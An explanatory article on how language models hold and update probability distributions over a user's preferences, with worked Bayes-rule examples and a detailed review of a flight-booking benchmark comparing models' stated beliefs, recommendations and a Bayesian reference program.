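# How language models state and update a probability distribution over a user's preferences

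## Preferences as a probability distribution, and how a choice should change it

Many companies now build assistants on large language models, which are programs that predict the next piece of text, to book travel, shop or answer questions. An assistant usually has to infer what its user wants from choices, complaints and the occasional stated wish. In one well-studied method, the assistant assigns a probability to each preference the user might have and revises the probabilities as evidence arrives. For a single feature such as price, the possibilities can sit on a preference scale from 1 (strongly prefers cheap) through 3 (no preference) to 5 (strongly prefers expensive). The assistant's belief is then five probabilities that add up to 100%.

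Early evidence fits many possible preferences, which a single best guess can't represent. Someone who chooses a short, expensive flight over a long, cheap one may prefer higher prices, or may dislike both high prices and long flights but dislike long flights more. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026) explain that the reference program in their flight-booking test keeps a whole distribution because of this ambiguity, as the preference that seems most likely now may turn out wrong a round later. A distribution also records how sure the assistant is, which helps it judge when to ask a question before booking.

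### Where the idea comes from

In AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people want, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues developed an influential version of the idea in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). They described a game between a person and a robot in which both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what that reward is, so the robot gains by learning about it. They proved that the two can play optimally even if the robot tracks only the current state of the world and its own belief about the reward.

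Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, contrast such "assistance games" with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training an assistant to produce answers that people rate highly. They argue that this method discourages clarifying questions and hedged answers because it rewards single responses. Their assistant helped a human build Minecraft houses without seeing the plan, which could be any of about 10^400. In one case it built the walls too high, and when the human broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant removed the rest. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies an assistant that observes the reward for what it did but cannot work out what its other options would have earned.

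A separate line of work learned preferences from language. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020), one player steered a robot around a field of coloured shapes with hidden values, while a second player, who could see the values, sent chat messages. Learning programs then took the first player's place. Two of them turned each message into a sentiment score and a list of the features it concerned, then fitted a weight to every feature by Bayesian linear regression, which treats the sentiment as a weighted sum of the features plus noise. They took "Good job" as evidence about everything the robot had just collected, and "I think Yellow is bad" as evidence about yellow alone. After each episode, the program revised its belief and acted on it. With live human teachers, the best version earned 42.8% of the highest possible score, compared with 44.3% for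 human learners. That version also assumed, among other things, that features the teacher did not mention were not worth having.

In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in flight booking. They gave each participant, who played the user, a set of weights on eight flight features and asked for a free-text description of the best of three flights. Their program used both the choice each message implied and its wording. If a user asks for "the JetBlue flight" and that flight is also the most expensive, the choice alone suggests a preference for expensive flights, but the wording suggests that the airline mattered more. The program combined both kinds of evidence into a probability distribution over the weights and updated it after every message. It then picked the right flight from new sets of three 59.1% of the time, compared with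 52.8% using only the implied choices and 57.8% using only the wording. A program given the exact values of three of the eight weights, and no information about the rest, would score 60.2%.

Later studies reuse this domain, including its three flights and short list of possible weights. Qiu and colleagues cut the features to four and dropped the free text, so the assistant learns only from the user's choices.

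### Bayes' rule for a choice

The flight studies describe a user by a reward function, a set of weights with one weight per feature. Each weight is −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, and these match levels 1 to 5 of the preference scale. The reward is linear, meaning that a flight's value is a weighted sum of its features:

reward = (price weight × price) + (duration weight × duration) + …

Prices and durations run from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest). A user with a price weight of −1 loses reward as the price rises.

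Before a choice, the assistant holds a probability for every possible reward function, its prior. The likelihood is the probability that a user with a given reward function would have made the choice just observed. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the belief after the choice:

posterior = prior × likelihood ÷ (the sum of prior × likelihood over all reward functions)

The posterior then becomes the prior for the next choice. If the pieces of evidence are independent given the true hypothesis, the belief after several of them is proportional to the first prior times the product of all the likelihoods (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026, *From Prompts to Posteriors*). The order of the evidence therefore makes no difference.

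With four features there are 5^4 − 1 = 624 possible users, because Qiu and colleagues leave out the user who is indifferent to every feature. That is few enough for a program, which they call the Bayesian Assistant, to apply the rule exactly to each one.

### Two turns worked by hand

Two features, price and duration, are enough to show how the rule behaves. Five possible weights for each give 25 combinations, and excluding the user who is indifferent to both leaves 24. Before any evidence, all 24 are equally likely.

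In turn 1 the user sees flight A (price 0.2, duration 0.8) and flight B (price 0.8, duration 0.2), and chooses B. B's reward exceeds A's by 0.6 × (price weight − duration weight), so B is the better flight exactly when the price weight is larger. A user with equal weights picks at random, so the likelihood of choosing B is one half. Qiu and colleagues write their likelihood as a yes-or-no test of consistency, but their simulated users break ties at random. The grid below shows the likelihood of the observed choice for every user.

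| Price weight ↓ / duration weight → | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| −0.5 | 1 | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1½ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | – | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ | 0 | 3½ |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ | 4½ |

The grid sums to 12, so dividing each row sum by 12 gives the posterior for price, which is 4.2, 12.5, 16.7, 29.2 and 37.5% for levels 1 to 5. Dividing the column sums by 12 gives the same percentages for duration, in reverse order. The assistant now gives more probability to the user liking expensive, short flights.

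In turn 2 the user chooses between two flights of equal duration, priced 0.2 and 0.6, and takes the cheaper one. Users with a negative price weight would always make that choice, users with a price weight of 0 would make it half the time, and users with a positive price weight would never make it. Bayes' rule therefore keeps the top two rows of the grid, halves the middle row and deletes the bottom two. Five users remain, and their entries in the grid sum to 3.

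| Belief (%) | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price, at the start | 20.8 | 20.8 | 16.7 | 20.8 | 20.8 |
| Price, after turn 1 | 4.2 | 12.5 | 16.7 | 29.2 | 37.5 |
| Price, after turn 2 | 16.7 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Duration, at the start | 20.8 | 20.8 | 16.7 | 20.8 | 20.8 |
| Duration, after turn 1 | 37.5 | 29.2 | 16.7 | 12.5 | 4.2 |
| Duration, after turn 2 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

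The belief about price has reversed. An assistant that had settled on the top level of each scale after turn 1 would have concluded that the user loves expensive, short flights, but turn 2 rules out that combination of preferences.

The duration rows show that the belief about duration moved a long way after turn 2, even though the two flights in that turn had the same duration. This happened because the choice in turn 2 changes how to interpret the one in turn 1, when the user took flight B, the more expensive flight. Turn 2 shows that the user doesn't prefer expensive flights, so the user must have chosen flight B for its short duration.

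The zeros come from assuming that the user never makes a mistake. Once a reward function has probability zero, no later evidence can raise it, because Bayes' rule multiplies the existing probability by the likelihood of the new evidence. A common softer assumption makes the probability of a choice proportional to exp(β × reward), where a larger β means a more consistent user. With β = 10, a user at price level 5 would take the cheaper flight in turn 2 about 1.8% of the time, so that choice would not rule out price level 5. Lin and colleagues set β to infinity, since their speakers mostly referred to the best flight. In a simulated navigation task, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot did best when it expected its teacher to be moderately consistent. A robot learns nothing from behaviour it expects to be random, and if it expects perfect behaviour, it cannot distinguish between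 the many rewards that would produce the same behaviour.

### From belief to recommendation

The expected utility of a flight is its reward averaged over the belief. To compute it, the assistant multiplies the reward for each possible user by that user's probability and adds up the results. If the reward is linear, the average of the weighted sum equals the sum with average weights, so the assistant can average each weight once and use those averages to score every flight. Linearity alone justifies this shortcut, although *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to treating the features as independent.

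After turn 2 the average weights are −0.42 for price and −0.83 for duration. Suppose the next pair is flight C (price 0.2, duration 0.6) and flight D (price 0.8, duration 0.2). C scores −0.58 and D scores −0.50, so the assistant should recommend D. Across the five users still possible, the probability that D is the favourite is two thirds. Calculating this probability requires the full distribution, because the averages rank the flights without showing how likely the recommendation is to be right.

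Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved a matching result for a robot that has finished learning and only has to act. It should behave as though the average reward were the true one. The result does not cover the learning phase, when an action can be worth taking for the information it provides.

### Three ways to read a model's belief

The Bayesian Assistant stores its belief as a table that anyone can print, but a language model has no such table, so researchers use three other methods to measure its belief.

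Researchers can ask the model to write out a probability for each level of the scale, which is called a verbalised distribution. This works with any model, including commercial ones that expose only their text output.

Researchers who have access to a model's next-token probabilities can take a token-scored distribution. The user asks the model to rate the user's preference for high or low prices from 1 to 5, and the researcher records the probability of each digit as the next token. Some probability usually goes to other words, so the five values must be rescaled to sum to 1. For example, if the digits 1 to 5 have probabilities of 0.30, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, dividing each by their sum, 0.70, gives 42.9, 28.6, 14.3, 7.1 and 7.1%. These percentages describe how likely the model is to give each answer, which may differ from how likely it thinks each level is. A model could think level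 2 is the most likely but far from certain and still answer "2" nearly every time, so its token-scored distribution would greatly overstate its certainty.

Researchers obtain a decoded belief without asking the model a question. They record the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing its output, and train a separate classifier, called a probe, to predict a distribution from them. Tsvilodub and colleagues do this for the flight task. However, a probe can only show that the information is present, and the model may reach its recommendation without using it.

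These readings can disagree. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, tested models' knowledge of language both ways and found that the models' stated judgements were worse than the probabilities read directly. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) reports a similar difference for choices. When an OpenAI model stated its choice probabilities, the resulting demand curve differed markedly from the one its actual choices implied.

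More recent evidence gives more support to simply asking a model for its probabilities. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a model's underlying belief from many of its responses, then measures how much of the predictive power a single stated probability retains. It retains over 90% for the best models and much less for weak ones. Most of the preference experiments used small or older models, so the results for weak models are probably the better guide to those experiments.

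### Measuring how far a belief is off

Given a correct posterior, the simplest measure of error is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. By this measure, the correct price belief moves by 0.67 between turn 1 and turn 2, and the correct duration belief moves by 0.33.

Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL, weights the errors differently. For a correct distribution p and a model's distribution q, it is the sum over all levels of p × log(p/q). It is 0 when the two match, and it depends on which distribution comes first. It becomes infinite if the model gives zero to a level that the correct distribution still allows, which can easily happen when a model writes round percentages. Filbry and colleagues avoid this by raising any model probability below one in a million to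 that floor. The choice of floor matters a good deal. If the correct distribution gives a level 50% and the model gives it 0%, that level adds about 6.6 to the divergence with their floor, and about 3.1 with a floor of one in a thousand (in natural logarithms). An average KL can therefore reflect a few written zeros more than the general quality of the updates.

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often things turn out to be true, so that the things to which it gives 70% are true about 70% of the time. An assistant can be calibrated without learning anything about any particular user. If it repeated the starting row of the table above after every choice, it would be perfectly calibrated over the 24 users.

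Filbry and colleagues distinguish calibration from coherence, which means only that a set of probabilities obeys the rules of probability. Giving 60% to one outcome and 50% to the only alternative is incoherent, whichever occurs. The team asked three models related forecasting questions. When they asked each question in a fresh conversation, more than half of the answer sets were incoherent in almost every test. Within a single conversation, the rate dropped to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. A researcher who asks about each preference in a separate conversation should expect some inconsistency from the separation alone.

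The same study bears on whether models can do the arithmetic in the two-turn example. It used invented worlds with eight protein types, gave models the prior and all the measurement probabilities in the prompt, and asked for the posterior after each experiment. Models that answered directly drifted far from the correct posterior within a few experiments. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, recent open models came close to a KL of zero. So current models can do the calculation when the prompt supplies all the probabilities. A user choosing flights supplies none of them, so the model has to use its own assumptions about how preferences lead to choices.

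### What separate scales lose

Asking about one feature at a time is the practical way to question a model. Four features need 20 probabilities on separate scales, whereas the joint table has 624 entries. Eight features need 40, and the joint table has 390,624. Qiu and colleagues ask feature by feature and multiply the answers together, which assumes that a user's preference on price is independent of their preference on duration. They call this a strong assumption and accept that it may not give the full picture of what a model believes. Probing studies also combine separate estimates in this way. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) trains one probe for an agent's position in a grid, another for whether it holds a key and a third for the state of a door, and combines their outputs into one factorised distribution.

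Storing the scales separately loses nothing needed to choose a flight immediately, because the average weights can be computed from the separate scales, but it causes errors at the next update. Suppose a program stores only the price and duration rows for turn 1 and multiplies them to rebuild the joint belief. The product gives 13.5% of the probability to combinations that turn 1 had ruled out or that the setup excludes, and it loses the constraint that the price weight cannot be lower than the duration weight. At turn 2, the price row updates correctly, but the duration row does not change.

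The program's probabilities for the duration weight stay at 37.5, 29.2, 16.7, 12.5 and 4.2%, but the correct ones are 66.7, 33.3, 0, 0 and 0%. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.33. The program's average duration weight is −0.42, half as strong as it should be. With this weight, flight C scores −0.33 and flight D scores −0.42, so the program wrongly recommends C.

Whether it matters that features are updated jointly or separately depends on the evidence. *QuickLAP* (2025), a system that learns a person's preferences from spoken and physical corrections, treats features separately when it interprets language, because people often address them separately. For example, "slow down and stay centered" contains one remark about speed and another about lane position, and each updates its own feature. A choice between whole options ties features together because it reveals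 a trade-off. Praise can do the same, since "good job" applies to everything the robot just did. Sumers and colleagues' sentiment-based programs kept a joint distribution that could represent such ties, while their neural network updated each feature separately. With live teachers, the network scored 35.0% and the simpler sentiment program 34.7%. These scores show no harm from updating features separately, but the two programs differed in too many other ways for a clean comparison.

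Unlike the program that stored only two rows, a language model in conversation can reread the whole exchange at every turn. It could in principle report the correct duration belief after turn 2, even though each question covers one feature. The person checking the model is more at risk of error. Anyone who calculates the "right" next answer from the model's previous per-feature answers would expect the duration belief to stay the same, and would mark a model that changed it correctly as wrong by 0.33. A fair check therefore has to start from the full table of possible users.

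## Asking for the distribution in a flight-booking test

Qiu and colleagues built their flight-booking task around a full table of possible users so that they could compare a language model's answer with the exact one after every round. Their study, released in March 2025 and revised in January 2026, is the most direct test so far of whether a model can report a distribution over someone's preferences, revise it after each choice and act on it.

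### The task

A flight in the test has a departure time, a duration, a number of stops and a price. The number of stops takes one of three values and each of the other features takes one of 11, which makes 3,993 different flights. The model reads each flight as ordinary text, for example a flight that departs at 2:00 PM, lasts 2 hr 30 min, has one stop and costs $370.

In each of five rounds, the simulated user shows the model three flights and asks which is best. The model recommends one, and the user either confirms the choice or corrects it by naming the preferred flight. The opening message tells the model that the user's preferences stay the same, that it must work them out, and that it may not reply that it needs more information. Confirmations and corrections both reveal which of the three flights the user likes best, so a model that guesses badly in the early rounds gets as much evidence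 as one that guesses well.

The test has one simulated user for each of the 624 reward functions, but 80 pairs of users are impossible to tell apart because one user's weights are all double the other's. For example, a user who cares only about price always takes the cheapest flight, whether the price weight is −0.5 or −1. Even after hundreds of rounds with such a user, the exact belief would be split evenly between levels 1 and 2 of the price scale, so a model that gave level 1 a probability of 100% would be overconfident.

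After every round, the researchers tested the model on 100 new sets of three flights without telling it whether it was right. The score therefore depends much more on what the model has learned about the user than on luck with a single set. Random guessing would score 33%.

The Bayesian Assistant, which starts with equal probabilities for all 624 users, picked the user's favourite flight 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. It missed some because several users usually remain possible after five choices. The 81% is a strong benchmark, but another method could score slightly higher, because the assistant picks the flight with the highest expected reward, which isn't always the one most likely to be the favourite.

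Most of the language models hardly improved when they only recommended a flight. Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B both scored 37% after the first round and 37% after the fifth. Meta's Llama 3 8B went from 36% to 38%, while the much larger Llama 3 70B rose from about 45% to 58%. An earlier version of the work, *Can Language Models Perform Implicit Bayesian Inference Over User Preference States?*, covered only the Gemma 2 family and also found almost no improvement.

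A flat line could mean that the model learns nothing about the user, or that it learns something but fails to use it when choosing. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers asked the models to state a probability distribution over the user's preferences.

### From a question to a recommendation

At the end of a round, the researchers copy the conversation and ask the model in the copy, "On a scale of 1 to 5, what is my preference for price?" The prompt then lists the five levels, from strongly preferring a cheaper flight to strongly preferring a more expensive one. The main conversation continues without the question or its answer, so asking cannot influence later recommendations. The researchers repeat this for each of the four features.

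The researchers use token scoring for the open models. They can't get token probabilities from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini or Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, so they prompt these two models to write a whole-number percentage for each level. In the paper's sample answer, the percentages for price are 70, 10, 15, 5 and 0. The researchers rescale each set of percentages to add up to 100, although they usually do already.

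Qiu and colleagues call both kinds of measurement "verbalized beliefs", which can mislead because only the two closed models, and Gemma 2 9B in one side comparison, wrote out percentages. Every other belief they report for a language model is token-scored.

A separate program then turns the four distributions into a choice. It multiplies them together to get a probability for every reward function, averages the weights and recommends the flight that scores highest. The multiplication assumes independent features, which does not affect an immediate recommendation. For the sample answer, the average price weight is

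(0.70 × −1) + (0.10 × −0.5) + (0.15 × 0) + (0.05 × 0.5) + (0 × 1) = −0.725

Many other distributions have the same average. A model that gave 72.5% to level 1 and 27.5% to level 3 would get identical recommendations. Halving all four average weights would also leave the recommendations unchanged, since halving every flight's score does not change the ranking. Belief-based accuracy therefore tests whether a model has the right balance between the features, but it barely tests whether the individual probabilities are right. A model that was equally overconfident about every feature would score just as well.

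### What the models reported and what they chose

The table gives the results after the fifth round, in per cent. Agreement is how often the direct and belief-based predictions were the same flight. The last column gives a baseline for agreement, calculated by assuming that the two predictions were related only through their accuracy and that errors were split evenly between the two wrong flights.

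| Assistant | Type of belief | Direct accuracy | Belief-based accuracy | Agreement | Agreement if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Token-scored | 37 | 48 | 46 | 34 |
| Llama 3 8B | Token-scored | 38 | 47 | 32 | 34 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Token-scored | 37 | 34 | 21 | 33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Verbalised | 42 | 50 | 44 | 36 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Verbalised | 51 | 57 | 53 | 40 |
| People | Questionnaire | 47 | 45 | 42 | 36 |

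Four of the five models did better when the program chose for them, by 6 to 11 percentage points. So they had learned something about the user that their own recommendations did not reflect. But they had not learned much, since the best belief-based score, Gemini's 57%, is about what the Bayesian Assistant achieves after a single round.

Qiu and colleagues describe the agreement figures as under 50%, which is true of every untrained model except Gemini. For Gemma, GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini, the two predictions matched 8 to 13 points more often than unrelated predictions would. Llama's matched no more often than unrelated ones, even though its beliefs were useful. Qwen's 21% is harder to explain because it is far below chance. Its ratings and recommendations must have been systematically biased in different directions. Anyone who asked Qwen 2.5 7B about a user's preferences would have learned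 almost nothing about the user and would have been misled about what the model would recommend.

For comparison, the researchers recruited 720 people to play the assistant, 15 for each of 48 simulated users. After every round, each person filled in a questionnaire that listed the five levels for every feature but did not ask for percentages. The comparison with the models is only approximate. People chose only among the flights in each round, so their last direct choice came after four rounds of feedback and their last questionnaire came after five. Their stated beliefs became steadily more accurate each round, but their choices did not always improve. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026), written by two of the researchers, reports that people gained more from the extra rounds than most of the models did. People's choices also disagreed with their stated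 beliefs about as often as GPT-4.1 Mini's did, so this inconsistency is not unique to language models.

The researchers suggest that people use simple rules, such as picking the cheapest flight, when they have little evidence. Their example is a user who mainly wanted to leave early and did not care about price. In two of the three rounds they show, 10 and 9 of the 15 people chose the cheapest flight. In the other round, five chose the $100 flight and six chose one at $370, so the example only partly supports the idea.

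### Changing the test for Gemma

The researchers then changed the test in several ways, using only Gemma 2 9B, to see whether an easier format would help. The scores are again percentages after the final round.

| Version of the test | Direct accuracy | Belief-based accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 37 | 48 |
| Earlier recommendations in the conversation all correct | 36 | 39 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 39 | 46 |
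| Features given as numbers from 0 to 1 | 36 | 39 |
| 30 rounds instead of five | 37 | 43 |
| Written percentages instead of token scores | 37 | 41 |
| Gemma's own distribution placed in the conversation | 38 | 53 |
| Exact posterior placed in the conversation | 38 | 62 |

Direct accuracy stayed between 36% and 39% throughout. Gemma did not benefit from thirty rounds, which supply six times as much evidence. The prompt for step-by-step reasoning asked the model to estimate a probability for each level of each feature and choose on that basis, as the external program does, but this did not help much either. Replacing times and prices with plain numbers lowered the belief-based score, so difficulty reading them was not the problem.

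The distribution Gemma states depends on more than the evidence. When the researchers rewrote the conversation so that the model appeared to have picked the user's favourite every time, its belief-based accuracy fell from 48% to 39%. An exact updater would do equally well in both versions, because the user's choices provide the same kind of evidence. The researchers also used this format to test the base version of Gemma, which has not been trained to follow instructions. It scored 36% on both measures.

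The last two rows of the table separate inferring a preference from using it. In one version, the researchers added Gemma's own latest distribution for every feature to the conversation as text before each recommendation. Its belief-based accuracy rose by 5 points, but its direct score did not improve. The text contains no new evidence about the user, so the gain probably comes from having a running record to build on.

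In the other version, the researchers replaced Gemma's distribution with the exact one from the Bayesian Assistant. Gemma no longer had to infer the user's preferences, but it still recommended the right flight only 38% of the time. The researchers allow that a different presentation might have worked better. Even so, this result is the study's clearest evidence that poor inference is not the only cause of Gemma's poor recommendations. Gemma also could not reliably use stated preferences to choose among three flights.

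Gemma's belief-based score in that version was 62%. If Gemma had repeated the percentages it was given, the program would have computed the Bayesian Assistant's average weights and scored 81%. Some of the loss may come from token scoring, which can overstate a model's certainty. Suppose the supplied belief about price is 40% for level 1, 30% for level 2 and 30% for level 3, for an average weight of −0.55. A model may sensibly answer "1", the most likely level, nearly every time, but token scoring then produces an average close to −1. If this exaggeration differs between features, it changes their relative weights, which determine the recommendation.

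Qiu and colleagues also varied how much each choice could reveal. They measured this by the information gain, the increase in the log probability of the user's true reward function:

gain = log(probability after the choice) − log(probability before the choice)

For example, if a choice raises that probability from 1 in 624 to 1 in 230, the gain is 1.0 in natural logarithms. The researchers drew 5,000 random sets of flights and selected those with the desired gain. The Bayesian Assistant became almost perfect after five highly informative choices. Untrained Gemma did no better with informative choices than with uninformative ones, and the gain computed from its own distributions was only weakly related to the exact gain. The versions of Gemma trained on this task did respond to informative choices.

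### Written percentages or token scores

Gemma scored 48% with token scoring and 41% with written percentages. The researchers conclude that the token-scored distribution is closer to the truth, and they cite a related 2023 result by Hu and Levy. However, a 7-point difference in recommendations is indirect evidence about the distributions, because being equally overconfident about every feature doesn't lower the score in this test.

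Research on other tasks is divided. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites a review by Steyvers and Peters, who found that the confidence models state in words is less reliable than the confidence recoverable from token probabilities, and more likely to be too high. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) relies on the opposite result from Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, who found that written-out distributions beat both token probabilities and a long string of sampled answers.

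These findings may contradict each other less than they seem to. An opinion study needs the whole spread of answers across a group of people, and a model's next-token probabilities can concentrate on one answer even when opinion is split. That fault has little effect on scores in the flight test. It could therefore be reasonable to prefer one method for choosing which flight to recommend and another for finding out how sure the model is.

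In practice, researchers often choose between token probabilities and written probabilities based on access and cost. In another of their experiments, Filbry and colleagues asked models whether a candidate animal fitted a series of questions and answers. They used token probabilities for models that answer directly and written probabilities for models that reason first. When a reasoning model's reply did not follow the required format, which happened less than once in 1,000 replies, they recorded 50% for "yes" and 50% for "no". *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) acknowledges Hu and Levy's argument but still asks models for written distributions over travel destinations. It considers written answers sufficient for testing whether the distributions are reproducible and keep their structure, and the alternatives were not feasible at its scale.

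In the table of results, the belief-based scores for GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro come from the method that did worse on Gemma. Their lead over the small open models could therefore be larger than it appears, or smaller if written answers suit stronger models better.

### The distribution before any evidence

Before the first round, Qiu and colleagues also asked two models for their priors. Gemma 2 9B put most of the probability on "no preference" for departure time, duration and price, and moderately favoured fewer stops. Gemini 1.5 Pro spread its probabilities more widely and favoured cheap, short and early flights, which is plausibly what most travellers want. Neither prior suits the test, in which users are exactly as likely to prefer long, expensive flights as short, cheap ones.

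van Steenkiste and Linzen write that untrained models often default to simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. Gemini's prior fits that description, but Gemma's answer on price does not. The research paper warns that the prior Gemma states may not be the one behind its recommendations. There is some reason to suspect this: the untrained models recommended flights to real travellers quite well before seeing any of their choices, which would be surprising if they had no view on price.

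A lopsided prior does little harm to a model that learns quickly. To test whether Gemma's prior still affected its accuracy after five rounds, the researchers measured how far each simulated user's weights were from the prior's average weights, after rescaling them so that equivalent users counted as the same. They then fitted a line relating this distance to final-round accuracy. Gemma's accuracy fell by about 10 points for each unit of distance, and distances ran from 0 to about 2. For the Bayesian Assistant, which starts from an even prior, accuracy rose by about 1 point per unit. Because Gemma's stated prior is close to neutral on everything except stops, the distance probably mainly reflects how much a user minds stops.

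One example follows a user whose preferences were far from Gemma's prior. Both Gemma and the Bayesian Assistant did badly at first. The Bayesian Assistant approached the true reward function within a few rounds, while Gemma kept giving high probability to reward functions that the user's choices had already contradicted.

A prior taken from a language model can still be useful if a separate learner updates it. *Agentic-Priors* (2026) uses such priors as the starting point for a Bayesian learner and tests it on several sets of choice data. On three of the datasets, one observed choice erased the prior's accuracy advantage over an uninformed start. On three others, an advantage of 2 to 4 points lasted to the end.

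### One correction, worked through

The paper prints a sample conversation from the version in which the model's own distribution goes into the context. It shows a belief changing after a single correction. The flights are:

| Flight | Departure | Duration | Stops | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2:00 PM | 2 hr 30 min | 1 | $370 |
| 2 | 10:00 PM | 4 hr 24 min | 0 | $730 |
| 3 | 3:36 PM | 16 hr 6 min | 0 | $900 |

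The model's initial distribution puts almost all the probability on the user having no preference about departure time. The model recommends Flight 2, and the user replies that Flight 1 is better. Flight 1 leaves earliest of the three, but the model's new distribution puts 93.2% on a preference for later flights.

The exact belief is not hard to work out. Judging by the values in the paper's examples, departure times run from 6 AM to 10 PM, durations from 30 minutes to 20 hours and prices from $100 to $1,000. On a scale from 0 to 1, Flight 1 is then 0.5 for departure, 0.1 for duration, 0.5 for stops and 0.3 for price. Flight 2 is 1, 0.2, 0 and 0.7, and Flight 3 is 0.6, 0.8, 0 and 0.9. Subtracting one flight's reward from another's shows that the user prefers Flight 1 to both of the others when

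−0.5 × departure weight − 0.1 × duration weight + 0.5 × stops weight − 0.4 × price weight > 0

−0.1 × departure weight − 0.7 × duration weight + 0.5 × stops weight − 0.6 × price weight > 0

Checking all 624 users against these conditions, and splitting ties equally, gives a total likelihood of 230. Users at departure levels 1 to 5 contribute 67.5, 61.5, 47.5, 34.5 and 19 respectively. Dividing each by 230 gives the exact posterior.

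| Belief about departure time (%) | Strongly earlier | Earlier | No preference | Later | Strongly later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample conversation, before | 0.3 | 1.0 | 97.6 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Sample conversation, after | 0.1 | 4.1 | 2.5 | 93.2 | 0.1 |
| Bayes' rule from an even start, before | 20.0 | 20.0 | 19.9 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Bayes' rule from an even start, after | 29.3 | 26.7 | 20.7 | 15.0 | 8.3 |

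The distribution should shift only slightly towards earlier flights. Flight 1 is also the shortest and cheapest, so the user may have chosen it for reasons unrelated to its departure time. The total variation distance between the model's final distribution and the exact one is 0.78.

The model's unusual starting point does not justify the result. A preference for later departures can only make Flight 1 less attractive relative to the other two, whatever else the user cares about. So if the features are independent in the belief, Bayes' rule cannot raise the probability of "later" relative to "no preference" after the user chooses Flight 1. In the sample, that ratio rises more than 3,000-fold. A Bayesian who started at 97.6% for "no preference" would have stayed close to it, because one choice among three flights is weak evidence about departure times.

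The sample that shows how to ask for percentages uses the same three flights, but this time the user chooses Flight 2, which costs nearly twice as much as Flight 1. The sample answer still gives 70% to a strong preference for cheap flights. Starting from equal probabilities, Bayes' rule gives 14.0, 17.3, 20.7, 24.0 and 24.0% for price levels 1 to 5, a slight lean towards expensive flights. The 70% figure is easier to defend than the answer about departure times, because the choice is weak evidence about price and an assistant that started with a strong, realistic expectation that people like cheap flights should mostly keep it.

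Both conversations illustrate the prompt format and are not measured averages. Gemma's belief-based accuracy was 53% in the version that the departure-time sample comes from. That is well above chance, and Gemma could not have reached it if most of its updates had gone the wrong way. The samples do show that an update can be wrong in size or direction. A model can move from near-certainty in one level to near-certainty in another on evidence that justifies a change of a few percentage points.

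### Newer models

The published scores for untrained models on this task still come from systems released in 2024 and 2025. When Tsvilodub and colleagues returned to the task in October 2026, they used the same small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. Untrained Gemma 2 9B recommended the same flight as the Bayesian Assistant at a rate close to chance, and the rate stayed close to chance when they reordered the evidence or made some of the user's choices random. Results from a related task suggest that newer models may still have part of the problem. In *BayesBench* (2026), larger models got better at inferring the user's type as they saw more film ratings, but still had trouble using this to predict new ratings accurately.

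*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to repeating the test on more capable models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models saw a user's choices over five rounds and had to predict the choice in a sixth, with eight features per flight instead of four. For each feature, they wrote the probabilities that the user preferred lower values, preferred higher values or had no preference.

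Their models could also ask the user questions, which Qiu and colleagues had not allowed. Before asking a question, the system had the model generate the possible answers and write a new distribution for each one. It then calculated how much asking would raise the expected reward, and asked only if the increase exceeded a set threshold. The model did the updating itself, because the system requested a new distribution each time instead of applying Bayes' rule.

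With no questions, GPT-4.1 earned an average reward of 0.17. With this method and a small penalty per question, it earned 0.36 after an average of 1.5 questions, the same as when it always asked four. When it asked until its confidence reached 90%, it averaged 2.8 questions and earned only 0.24. Gemini 2.5 Flash's reward rose from 0.16 to 0.30 with about 1.6 questions. These rewards can't be compared with the accuracies above, but they suggest that a written distribution can be good enough to choose a useful question. It is less clear whether the probabilities were right, because Dong and colleagues had no exact posterior to compare them with and checked only how often the level the model thought most likely was the true one.

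## Training a model on a Bayesian program's guesses

Changing the prompt barely improved Gemma's recommendations, so Qiu and colleagues tried fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a small set of chosen examples. They generated 10 five-round dialogues with each of the 624 simulated users, 6,240 in all, and trained Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict the assistant's lines. Each of those lines only names a flight, and the dialogues never mention a probability or a preference scale.

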